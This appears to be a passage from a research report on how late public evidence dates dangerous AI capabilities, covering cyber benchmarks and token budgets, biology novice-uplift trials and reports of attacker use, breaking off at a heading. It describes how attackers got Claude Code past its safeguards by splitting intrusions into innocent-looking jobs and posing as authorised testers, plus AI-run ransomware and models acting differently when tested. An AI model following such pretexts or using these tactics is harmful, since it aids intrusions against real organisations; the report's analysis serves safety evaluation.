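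The original design had none of these changes, and no single one explains the result. When Palisade removed them one at a time, the finished system solved 3 fewer puzzles without the extra programs, 3 fewer without the plan, 4 fewer when cut back to ten turns, and 8 fewer without the format feature. A tester who forgot any one of them would still have scored 85% or more.

Turtayev and colleagues suspected that the models might have seen some of the puzzles in training. They told the agent to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine right, seven of them on puzzles that looked easy enough to solve in a turn or two. Subtracting all nine would lower the headline result from 81 of 85 to 72. The check could not rule out subtler help from the training data, and Palisade thought the data probably did include some of the puzzles.

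Palisade used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, so a model that could solve more than 90% of these puzzles had existed for about four months when the paper appeared.

### Refusals and further training

A model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. Companies train their models to decline requests for help with crime, so a model may fail a hacking test that it could have passed. Developers can avoid this by testing a version without safeguards, such as Anthropic's "helpful only" version, and AISI ran its Zero Energy tests with the models' cyber safeguards off. Most academics can't do this. Palisade used the versions that OpenAI sells to any customer, so refusals may have lowered its scores. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and the kinds of extra effort described here don't fix that.

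Further training, which neither Google's team nor Palisade used, is harder to interpret because it can add an ability as well as reveal one. If a model succeeds after a small amount of training on a few examples, it probably had most of the skill already, but if it needs months of training, the result is closer to a new model and should have its own date.

Large-scale training can change what models do. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compared models trained to reason at length before answering with models that were not. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch could not separate the effect of this training from that of the larger computing budgets that arrived in the same months.

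The date also depends on who can do the training. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) are public. If modest retraining would give such a model a dangerous skill, outsiders have been able to add that skill since the day the model was released, whatever the developer's tests showed.

### Larger computing budgets

Token caps did little harm when models got stuck early and wasted any extra budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular published in March 2026, found that this had changed with models released from November 2025 onwards. AISI ran part of its private set of hacking tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, using software that condensed the model's earlier work so that it could keep going. About 8% of the tasks took between 10 million and 50 million tokens to solve. Each doubling of the budget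 raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of the same size takes about twice as many extra tokens as the last.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach on seven benchmarks, five of them outside cybersecurity. They deliberately used simple methods: larger budgets, automatic summaries and permission to submit more than one answer. Their results therefore show the least that extra computing power can do, and a skilled team might get more from it.

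| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
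| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. HealthBench scores barely changed with about 600 times the usual budget, so the token cap probably doesn't explain a low score on that test. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens, so their true limits are unknown.

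Token caps reduce measured performance most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter for a dangerous capability. No model finished The Last Ones, the 20-hour network attack, on fewer than 30 million tokens.

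AISI also estimated the length of hacking task, in human working time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models make better use of the extra tokens, so the trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget. A forecaster who relies on tests with a low token limit will underestimate both how capable the models are and how fast they are improving.

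AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. Testers who want to know which model first had a capability therefore have to rerun the older models at the larger budget too.

### How far academic tests trail the best models

Much of the research that people cite about AI's limits tests older or cheaper models. This is a different problem from weak elicitation, but it also delays the date when a capability is first reported. Gringras and Salahshoor searched 112,303 records and found 18,574 papers that test language models in applied fields. They scored each paper's most capable model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The median gap is 10.45 points and has been growing by 4.07 points a year.

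In 995 of the papers from 2025 and early 2026, the most capable model tested was GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022, or something older. Most of these papers named only "ChatGPT", which the audit counted as GPT-3.5. Few papers describe their elicitation. Of the papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode and were available in full, 21% stated whether the mode was on. Just over 1% disclosed every relevant setting. The audit's 10.45 points reflect only the choice of model, so any loss from poor prompts or missing tools is additional.

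Abstracts are also becoming less specific. About half draw conclusions about "AI" in general, and the odds that an abstract does so rose by 23% with each year of publication.

Gringras and Salahshoor point out that the papers' negative findings can still be correct even if the models tested were behind the frontier. They had expected papers with negative conclusions to use models further behind the best than papers with positive ones, but found no clear difference. This is some evidence against the idea that old models account for most of the pessimism in this literature.

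The size of the gap depends on test dates that Gringras and Salahshoor mostly had to estimate. They assumed a delay of 180 days between test and publication. The median gap falls to 3.83 points if the delay is a year and rises to 14.84 if there is no delay. Papers that state a test date show a much smaller gap of 3.52 points. Their researchers may be more careful, or the 180-day assumption may be wrong for the other papers.

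### From a performance gap to a dating error

A gap in points becomes a gap in time once the speed of progress is known. Suppose that the best models' scores rise by *s* points a month, and that weak testing or an old model lowers the recorded score by *g* points. The recorded score then reaches any given level later than the true one, by the time the trend takes to climb *g* points:

dating error (months) = *g* / *s*.

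Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.17 a month. For the audit's median paper, the formula gives 10.45 / 1.17, or about nine months.

| Papers and assumed test date | Median gap (points) | Dating error at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that state their test date | 3.52 | 3.0 months |
| All scored papers, tested a year before publication | 3.83 | 3.3 months |
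| All scored papers, tested 180 days before publication | 10.45 | 9.0 months |
| All scored papers, tested on publication day | 14.84 | 12.7 months |

The last row in effect compares each model with the best one available on the day the paper came out. This row is relevant to anyone who takes a new paper as a description of current AI. If the gap keeps growing by 4.07 points a year, the error will grow by about three and a half months a year.

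These figures are rough, mainly because of the slope. Before reasoning models, the index rose by only 6 points a year, and at that rate a gap of 10.45 points corresponds to 21 months. Many of the audited papers date from that period. The slope may now be steeper than 14 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above the 168 that Epoch's trend line gives for that month. One model does not establish a new trend, but if the true slope were now 28 points a year, the nine months would shrink to four and a half.

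A figure from Epoch AI also allows a direct check of the formula. Since January 2026, the best models with public weights have trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points, which the formula converts to a delay of nearly seven months. Epoch measured the delay at four months. The formula puts the audit's papers nine months behind the best models, much closer to the audit's own rough calendar measure of about ten months. An estimate from the formula could easily be wrong by several months in either direction.

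A general index can also misdate a specific capability. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model scores 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. At 14 points a year, the gap between the two subjects equals about five months of progress. Models with public weights lag by six to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, compared with the four months Epoch found on its general index. Epoch also warns that the recent acceleration shows up mainly in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically, so skill at making biological weapons, for example, may not rise at the same speed.

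A trend for the specific capability is a better basis for the estimate, where one exists. AISI's tests gave task lengths of 2 hours with the smaller budget and 14 hours with the larger one, a factor of seven, or 2.8 doublings. AISI had estimated that the task length at the smaller budget doubles every 4.7 months. If that continues, tests with the smaller budget will first show success at 14-hour tasks about 13 months after tests with the larger one (2.8 × 4.7).

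The estimate is different for a capability that small-budget tests have only just revealed. At the larger budget the trend is about 60% steeper, with a doubling roughly every 2.9 months. Tests with that budget would have shown success at 2-hour tasks about eight months earlier (2.8 doublings × 2.9 months). When the two trends have different slopes, the size of the error depends on whether one measures forward from the true date or back from the late one.

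### The tester's skill and the attacker's effort

Project Naptime suggests that a high score after weeks of engineering reflects the model as well as the engineers. It is the best case for crediting the engineers alone, because some of the world's leading vulnerability researchers had been working on it since mid-2023. In twenty attempts on the buffer overflow test, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 with Meta's prompt and 0.21 with Naptime, while GPT-4 Turbo went from 0.20 to 1.00. Since the engineers and tools were the same, most of the difference between those gains must come from the model.

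Skill built into software also spreads easily. Palisade put its code online, so later users needed much less expertise than the people who wrote it. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% on its cyber ranges when testers raised the token budget from 10 million to 100 million, and noted that this required no particular technical sophistication.

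Repeated attempts are well within reach of an ordinary criminal, provided that the failed ones do not alert anyone. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. If a model succeeds once in twenty attempts at $10 each, a success costs about $200.

Longer attacks cost more. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, a critical blog post about AISI's first Mythos Preview result, argues that a human expert would have done the same job more cheaply, quickly and reliably. This may well have been true in April 2026, and it is a good reason to doubt that skilled gangs would have switched to the model at once. It matters less for attackers without such an expert, and it does not change the date on which the model could do the task.

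Some kinds of effort inflate a score. In half of their runs on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct and let it try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts doubled the success rate with this feedback but raised it by only about 40% without it. Someone with a real research question has no answer key, so the higher figure overstates how well the model would do for them. Hacking is different because an attacker can usually see whether an exploit has worked.

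How much effort a test should use therefore depends on whose attack one is trying to date. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a model's success across a range of budgets instead of at a single one. Results at the high end indicate what a well-funded group could do, and those at the low end indicate what almost anyone could do. A state with a large budget may have a capability many months before a lone criminal can afford it, so a single date can be right for only one of them.

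## Controlled trials of whether AI helps novices in biology

A model can take over a simulated network on its own, but making a biological weapon requires a person to work in a laboratory. The capability that matters is therefore what a person can do with a model's help, and testing the model alone measures only part of it. Some researchers have run trials in which one group gets an AI system and another gets only the internet. These trials come closer to measuring that capability than any test score does, but they are slow and mostly small, and the models in them are out of date by the time the results appear.

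### What a biology test score leaves out

The most cited score comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems in virology. In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took the test, even on questions in their own specialities. This supports the claim that o3 was better than most virologists at answering such questions, but doesn't show that an amateur using it could do a virologist's work.

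*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's expert baseline. The experts had not seen the questions before, had 15 to 30 minutes for each one, and could use any resource except AI and their colleagues. Each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it marks exactly the true ones. The experts averaged about 22%, partly because a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Someone who judges each of six statements correctly 80% of the time will get the whole question right only 26% of the time (0.8^6).

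So the baseline is an expert working alone and fairly fast, whereas a virologist at work can spend a week on a problem and consult colleagues. This difference matters for any claim that AI has "passed human experts", and such claims often rest on even weaker baselines. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure reliably how people and models differ. They recommended standards for designing and running such comparisons and provided a checklist for reporting them.

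Even with a perfect expert baseline, a benchmark score would not show how much AI helps a novice. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A novice may not know which details matter, what to ask next, or when an answer is wrong. Real laboratory evidence is also messier than test material. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a benchmark of raw experimental data in November 2026, notes that existing benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers and so may miss the ambiguity of everyday work.

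A randomised controlled trial deals with this by assigning people to the two groups by chance. Chance spreads talent and earlier experience roughly evenly, so a large enough difference in results must come from access to the AI system. Researchers usually express the uplift as a ratio:

uplift = share who succeed with AI / share who succeed with the internet alone.

The second number is the baseline that a benchmark lacks.

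### Trials that scored written plans

The first widely reported evidence came from an exercise with no control group. In a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described in *Can Large Language Models Democratize Access to Dual-Use Biotechnology?* (2023), Soice and colleagues asked students without scientific training to find out whether chatbots would help someone cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested candidate pathogens and outlined how a person might obtain them. Critics objected that no group of students had tried the same task with a search engine, so nobody could tell whether the chatbots had added anything to what was already online. The exercise also didn't test whether the students could have used the advice.

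Two studies in early 2024 added a control group. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research organisation RAND had 36 people plan an attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. The difference in how workable the plans were was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain it. Average scores were slightly lower with one of the two models and slightly higher with the other. Both models were public chatbots from 2023 with their ordinary safeguards, and they often refused to help.

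OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, using a version of GPT-4 that was less likely to refuse requests. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 gave a different result. Participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. This was one reason Anthropic put stronger safeguards on the model. But trials like this have had very few participants, 8 to 10 in some cases, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Developers also withhold much of the method for security reasons. A researcher interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*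 (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) complained that companies often don't say in the documents they publish with their models whether participants had a day or a week, or whether the task was a multiple-choice exam or a planning exercise.

By 2026 Anthropic was also testing more skilled people. In a trial reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, but no plan was fully workable.

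All these studies scored documents. A good plan is probably necessary for an attack, but it isn't sufficient, and a study that scores only plans can't show how many participants would have failed in the lab.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Before 2026, published trials of hands-on laboratory work were short or had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial with 153 participants, which the non-profit Active Site ran between 26 June and 22 August 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

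The tasks used low-risk materials to mimic the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants were told what to achieve but had to find a method themselves, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked.

The trial randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The AI group could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The internet group could search the web and watch videos, but software blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

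Hong and colleagues decided in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show whether AI helped or hindered them.

The results on individual tasks looked a little better for AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, all except DNA assembly. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group (p = 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63% (p = 0.025), but Hong and colleagues tested several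 outcomes without adjusting for multiple comparisons, so one such result is weak evidence. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks and allows for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit). They put the probability of some benefit at about 86%.

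The 1.4-fold figure is easy to misquote as the uplift in building a virus. The estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The raw completion rates of 5.2% and 6.6% give a ratio of only 0.79. The statistical model's estimate is higher because it also draws on the better results in the other tasks and on the results for each core task separately. This is reasonable with so few completions, but the researchers chose the method after the fact, so the estimate deserves less weight than a measure fixed beforehand.

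### How low completion weakened the trial

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. That required about 75 people in each group. They recruited enough people, but fewer completed the tasks than they had assumed.

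| Task | Internet group, assumed | Internet group, actual | AI group, assumed | AI group, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Producing a virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The planners predicted the internet group's success rate at growing cells almost correctly, but they greatly overestimated it for the other two core tasks. Because so few participants succeeded at those two, almost no one passed all three, as the trial required.

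The internet group had five successes, so the AI group would have needed 13 for the difference to be statistically significant on the test that Hong and colleagues used. They calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17%). Under the formula used in the original plan, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to detect a doubling of the success rate itself, from 6.6% to 13.2%.

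The result is much stronger evidence about the AI group's success rate than about the ratio between the two groups' rates. Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, which gives a 95% interval that reaches only to about 13%. For novices using those models for eight weeks, this rules out both the planners' 40.4% and the 27% that outside forecasters expected. It doesn't settle whether AI doubled a small chance of success. That matters for security because, if many people tried, doubling a small chance would double the expected number who succeeded.

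For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to forecast the results before they were known. The median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group.

| Forecasters | Internet group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
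| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner, though 17 virologists are too few to prove much. After the result, forecasters' median probability of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%.

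### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found much more uplift when novices worked only on a computer. Their eight sets of tasks included the Virology Capabilities Test, several other sets of biology questions, and longer problems that involved programming. Participants with AI could choose from models similar to those in the laboratory trial and spend up to 13 hours on the most involved tasks. They did better than participants with only the internet on seven of the eight sets of tasks.

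On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, above the experts' 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% and 41.3%, and experts scored 31.0%. Experts did better on a test of molecular biology, with 32.5% against 25.3% for novices with AI. Novices with AI beat the expert baseline on three of the four tests that had one. The experts were not allowed to use AI, so these results do not show that a novice with AI matches an expert with AI.

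The 4.16 in the headline result, that AI made novices "4.16 times more accurate", is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. That is still a very large effect, and the interval around the odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87) excludes a small one.

The design was weaker than the laboratory trial's. Ten people without a scientific background answered the question-based tests over two months, alternating between AI and no AI instead of switching at random. Another 47, with scientific training and programming experience, did the longer problems, usually one each. A few participants found some of the test questions posted online in full. Some had experience testing language models, so they may have been better at using them than an ordinary novice. None of these faults looks big enough to explain such a large gap on so many tests, but ten people are a weak basis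 for an exact figure.

### Why the results differ

The two results conflict partly because of the choice of units. AI raised success at growing cells by 13.5 percentage points in the laboratory trial, and overall accuracy by a little over 12 points in the computer study. As a ratio, the laboratory gain looks small because more than half the internet group succeeded without AI, while the computer study's gain looks huge because hardly anyone in its internet group did. Units don't explain the whole difference, since the upper end of the laboratory trial's pooled interval is a ratio of 2.62, well below the computer study's three and a half.

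The usual explanation is physical skill, part of what biologists call tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practice and find hard to write down. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. This fits the idea that some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from text.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that this explanation groups together skills of very different difficulty. They say a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, whereas learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They also argue that the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills. In the laboratory trial, 55% of novices learned to grow cells in eight weeks without AI or a teacher, which supports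 their claim about basic skills. The trial gives their argument less support on the later tasks, which most participants failed.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint project of SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. It looked at the DNA assembly task, which begins with choosing the pieces and method, a step that can be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis had recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. The bench work had looked like the obstacle because only 12 of the 56 succeeded.

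| AI group, DNA assembly | People |
|---|---|
| In the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 29 people who began lab work with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. The original coding implied a success rate of 21% (12 of 56). Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that some of those who chose wrongly might have failed in the lab too. The 29 may also have been more capable than the rest. But the models often gave bad advice at a step that needed no manual skill, so the trial doesn't prove that manual skill is the barrier. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

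The choice of task also matters. In the computer study, the only set where AI did not help asked participants to design an approach to a virology problem, and the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper. The internet group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI would have helped most with finding the paper. If they are right, a trial can show large or small uplift depending on how much the organisers give both groups at the start. A missing section in the instructions and some refusals also make the result harder to interpret.

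In both studies, people got less help from the models than the models could provide. The best model working alone outscored novices with AI on most of the tests that compared them. On the molecular biology test, it scored 49.2%, nearly twice the novices' 25.3%. The novices did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, scoring 27.8% to the best model's 21.1%. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the models could examine and comment on pictures. People who used the models more were not more successful, so telling people to use them more would probably not have been enough.

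This creates an elicitation gap on the user's side. Better supporting software can close the gap when a model works alone, but here the novice has to learn to ask good questions and spot bad answers. An industry researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner may show little uplift at first but succeed after six months of practice with the same tools. An eight-week trial with four hours of training measures uplift at that early stage.

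### What a trial can date

The computer study gives a fairly clear latest possible date for the capability. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, about halfway through the collection of answers to the question-based tests, so novices could gain a great deal on tasks of this kind by the middle of 2025. The paper appeared in 2026, and dating the capability from its publication would place it at least half a year too late. Models before Opus 4 might have given much the same uplift even earlier.

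The laboratory trial can only help set the earliest date the capability could have appeared, and only for a large effect. It is good evidence that, in August 2025, AI was not yet enabling a quarter of novices to complete the core tasks in eight weeks. It can't rule out a smaller uplift, and it doesn't cover people with more time, better training or some laboratory experience. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on routes that nobody studied.

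That evidence also became outdated quickly. One of the trial's senior researchers, in an account published by METR (2026), counted four new frontier models launched while it was running. Participants got two newer models as they came out, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but they had Opus 4.1 only for the last week. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the final session. Epoch AI estimated that the best models were gaining 14 points a year on its general index. At that rate, they had gained about 7 points by the time the results appeared and would have gained about 18 by December 2026. Someone who cites the trial in December 2026 to show that AI "does not" help novices in the laboratory is describing models more than fifteen months old, and newer models no longer make some of their errors.

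Trials are harder to repeat for each new model than benchmarks because they need new participants every time. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker benchmarks that companies can run on every model in between. If one trial found no large uplift and the next one did, the capability would have appeared in the six months or so between them. Time is a bigger obstacle than money. The laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year, but its $1.9 million cost was less than the estimated $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark.

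Such a series would detect only large increases unless the trials had more participants. After learning the 2025 result, the median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' survey expected 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If those forecasts are right, another trial with 153 people would probably find no statistically significant effect in either year. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that more advanced models could produce greater uplift. Their evidence directly concerns what went wrong in 2025, so the 7% forecast should be treated with some caution.

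Repeated trials also need the same baseline each time, although a group with internet access but no AI is increasingly artificial now that many people use AI for everyday searches. If every trial compares the newest model with whatever tools are normal that year, uplift can look small each time while the total change since 2022 becomes very large. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. For establishing when a capability first appeared, it is better to keep one group without AI in every trial, even if that condition is no longer realistic, and to report the comparison with current tools separately.

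Public evidence about biology is thinner than about hacking. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to derive numerical thresholds from estimates of expected harm. They proposed a working calculation for cyberattacks but found too little evidence to support one for biology. For commercial or security reasons, researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees. The published trials also mostly test novices. Testing whether AI helps expert teams design something new would be much harder, because experts are hard to recruit and there is no agreed definition of success.

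Automation may change which people a trial needs to include. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a plain-language request into a molecular biology experiment and direct the instruments that carry it out. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and fixed some of its breakdowns, and its creators did not measure how much a novice could gain from it. If such laboratories become common, novices' lack of laboratory skill will matter less, and the low completion rates of 2025 will be a poor guide to what they can do.

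## Reports of first use by attackers

Tests and trials measure what a model, or a person using one, can do under conditions that researchers have arranged, which may not be realistic. When somebody uses a model to break into a real company, the task is real, and the attack proves that the capability existed by that day and that someone was willing to use it. But reports of attacks are often weaker evidence than a good test, because attackers hide what they do, victims tend to keep quiet, and nobody runs the same attack without AI for comparison.

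### Who can see the evidence

To show that attackers have used AI in a new way, an investigator needs three pieces of evidence, each held by different people: that an AI system did the work, that its user was an attacker, and that nobody had done it earlier.

The company that runs a model has the best evidence that it was used in an attack. Its logs record each account's requests, when they were made, and the model's answers. Outsiders can rarely read these logs, which also leave out whatever the attacker did elsewhere and may identify the wrong person. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), attackers now get anonymous access to the best models through middlemen and automated sign-ups. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a victim's API key, a code that lets software use a model at the key owner's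 expense, and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. If an attacker runs a model with public weights on their own computer, no company has logs of its use.

Anyone who obtains a malicious program can look for traces of AI in its code. Some traces are conclusive. For example, PROMPTSPY, a piece of Android spyware, contains a fixed prompt and the name of a Gemini model. It sends the model a description of the phone's screen, and the model chooses where to tap. More often, the only evidence is the style of the code. Investigators find many samples in VirusTotal, a database where anyone can upload suspicious files, so a sample's presence there doesn't prove that anyone has used it in an attack.

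Victims have records of what an intruder did and how fast. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity concluded with high confidence that a group apparently linked to China was using language models. As The Stack reported, Volexity warned that no single piece of data could prove this. It based its conclusion on the combination of senseless decisions, a fast pace and an unusual variety of campaigns.

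Investigators attribute an attack to a group by comparing its tools, targets and habits with those in earlier cases. Attribution helps in judging how much AI contributed, since a skilled state agency might have managed the same attack without AI, but it does little to establish when the capability first appeared.

### PromptLock

In August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. ESET named the program PromptLock and said it had found Windows and Linux versions on VirusTotal.

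The evidence that PromptLock used AI was very strong, because the program contained fixed prompts that it sent to gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, running locally. The model wrote short scripts, and the program ran them to list the victim's files, inspect them, copy out selected data and encrypt the rest. ESET said in its announcement that it had not seen PromptLock in any real attack and believed it was a proof of concept or unfinished work.

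PromptLock was a research project that Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University, and his colleagues had built to demonstrate that language models could carry out a complete ransomware attack. ESET learned this two days after its announcement, according to *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, published by the university's engineering school, NYU Tandon. In an update on 3 September, ESET said the news supported its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept, and that its findings remained valid because the samples were still "the first known case of AI-powered ransomware".

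ESET's reply is fair but incomplete. The program existed and used AI as ESET described, and ESET had never claimed that criminals were using it. But ESET had called the program malware and presented it alongside a warning about criminal gangs, so many readers understandably thought that criminals had built it. PromptLock belongs on a list of AI capabilities, under the earlier date when the university team got it working, but not on a list of AI-enabled crimes.

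By November 2025 there was better evidence of criminal use. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers were deploying new AI-enabled malware "in active operations", including tools that changed their behaviour while running. But six months later, Google's researchers still described much of this malware as experimental.

### Anthropic's espionage report

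PromptLock certainly used AI, but its supposed attacker turned out not to exist. By contrast, outsiders had to trust the company that ran the model for almost everything in the most disputed report of 2025.

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025, Anthropic said that in mid-September it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins. It believed this was the first documented case of a large cyberattack carried out mostly without human intervention.

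The attackers had written software that split each intrusion into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms doing authorised tests. Claude mapped the target's network, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack.

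Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. It inferred this from the pace and volume of requests and from the pattern of activity, including how much more data went into the model than text came out. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing an exploit, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The person's share of the time was therefore roughly 1% to 14%.

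However, time is a poor measure of who did the work, because the examples leave out the days or weeks that people must have spent building the software and choosing targets. In the full report, the 80% to 90% refers to "tactical" work, which excludes such decisions, but Anthropic applied the figure to the whole campaign in its shorter public summary. Anthropic also first wrote in the summary that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second.

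#### The case against

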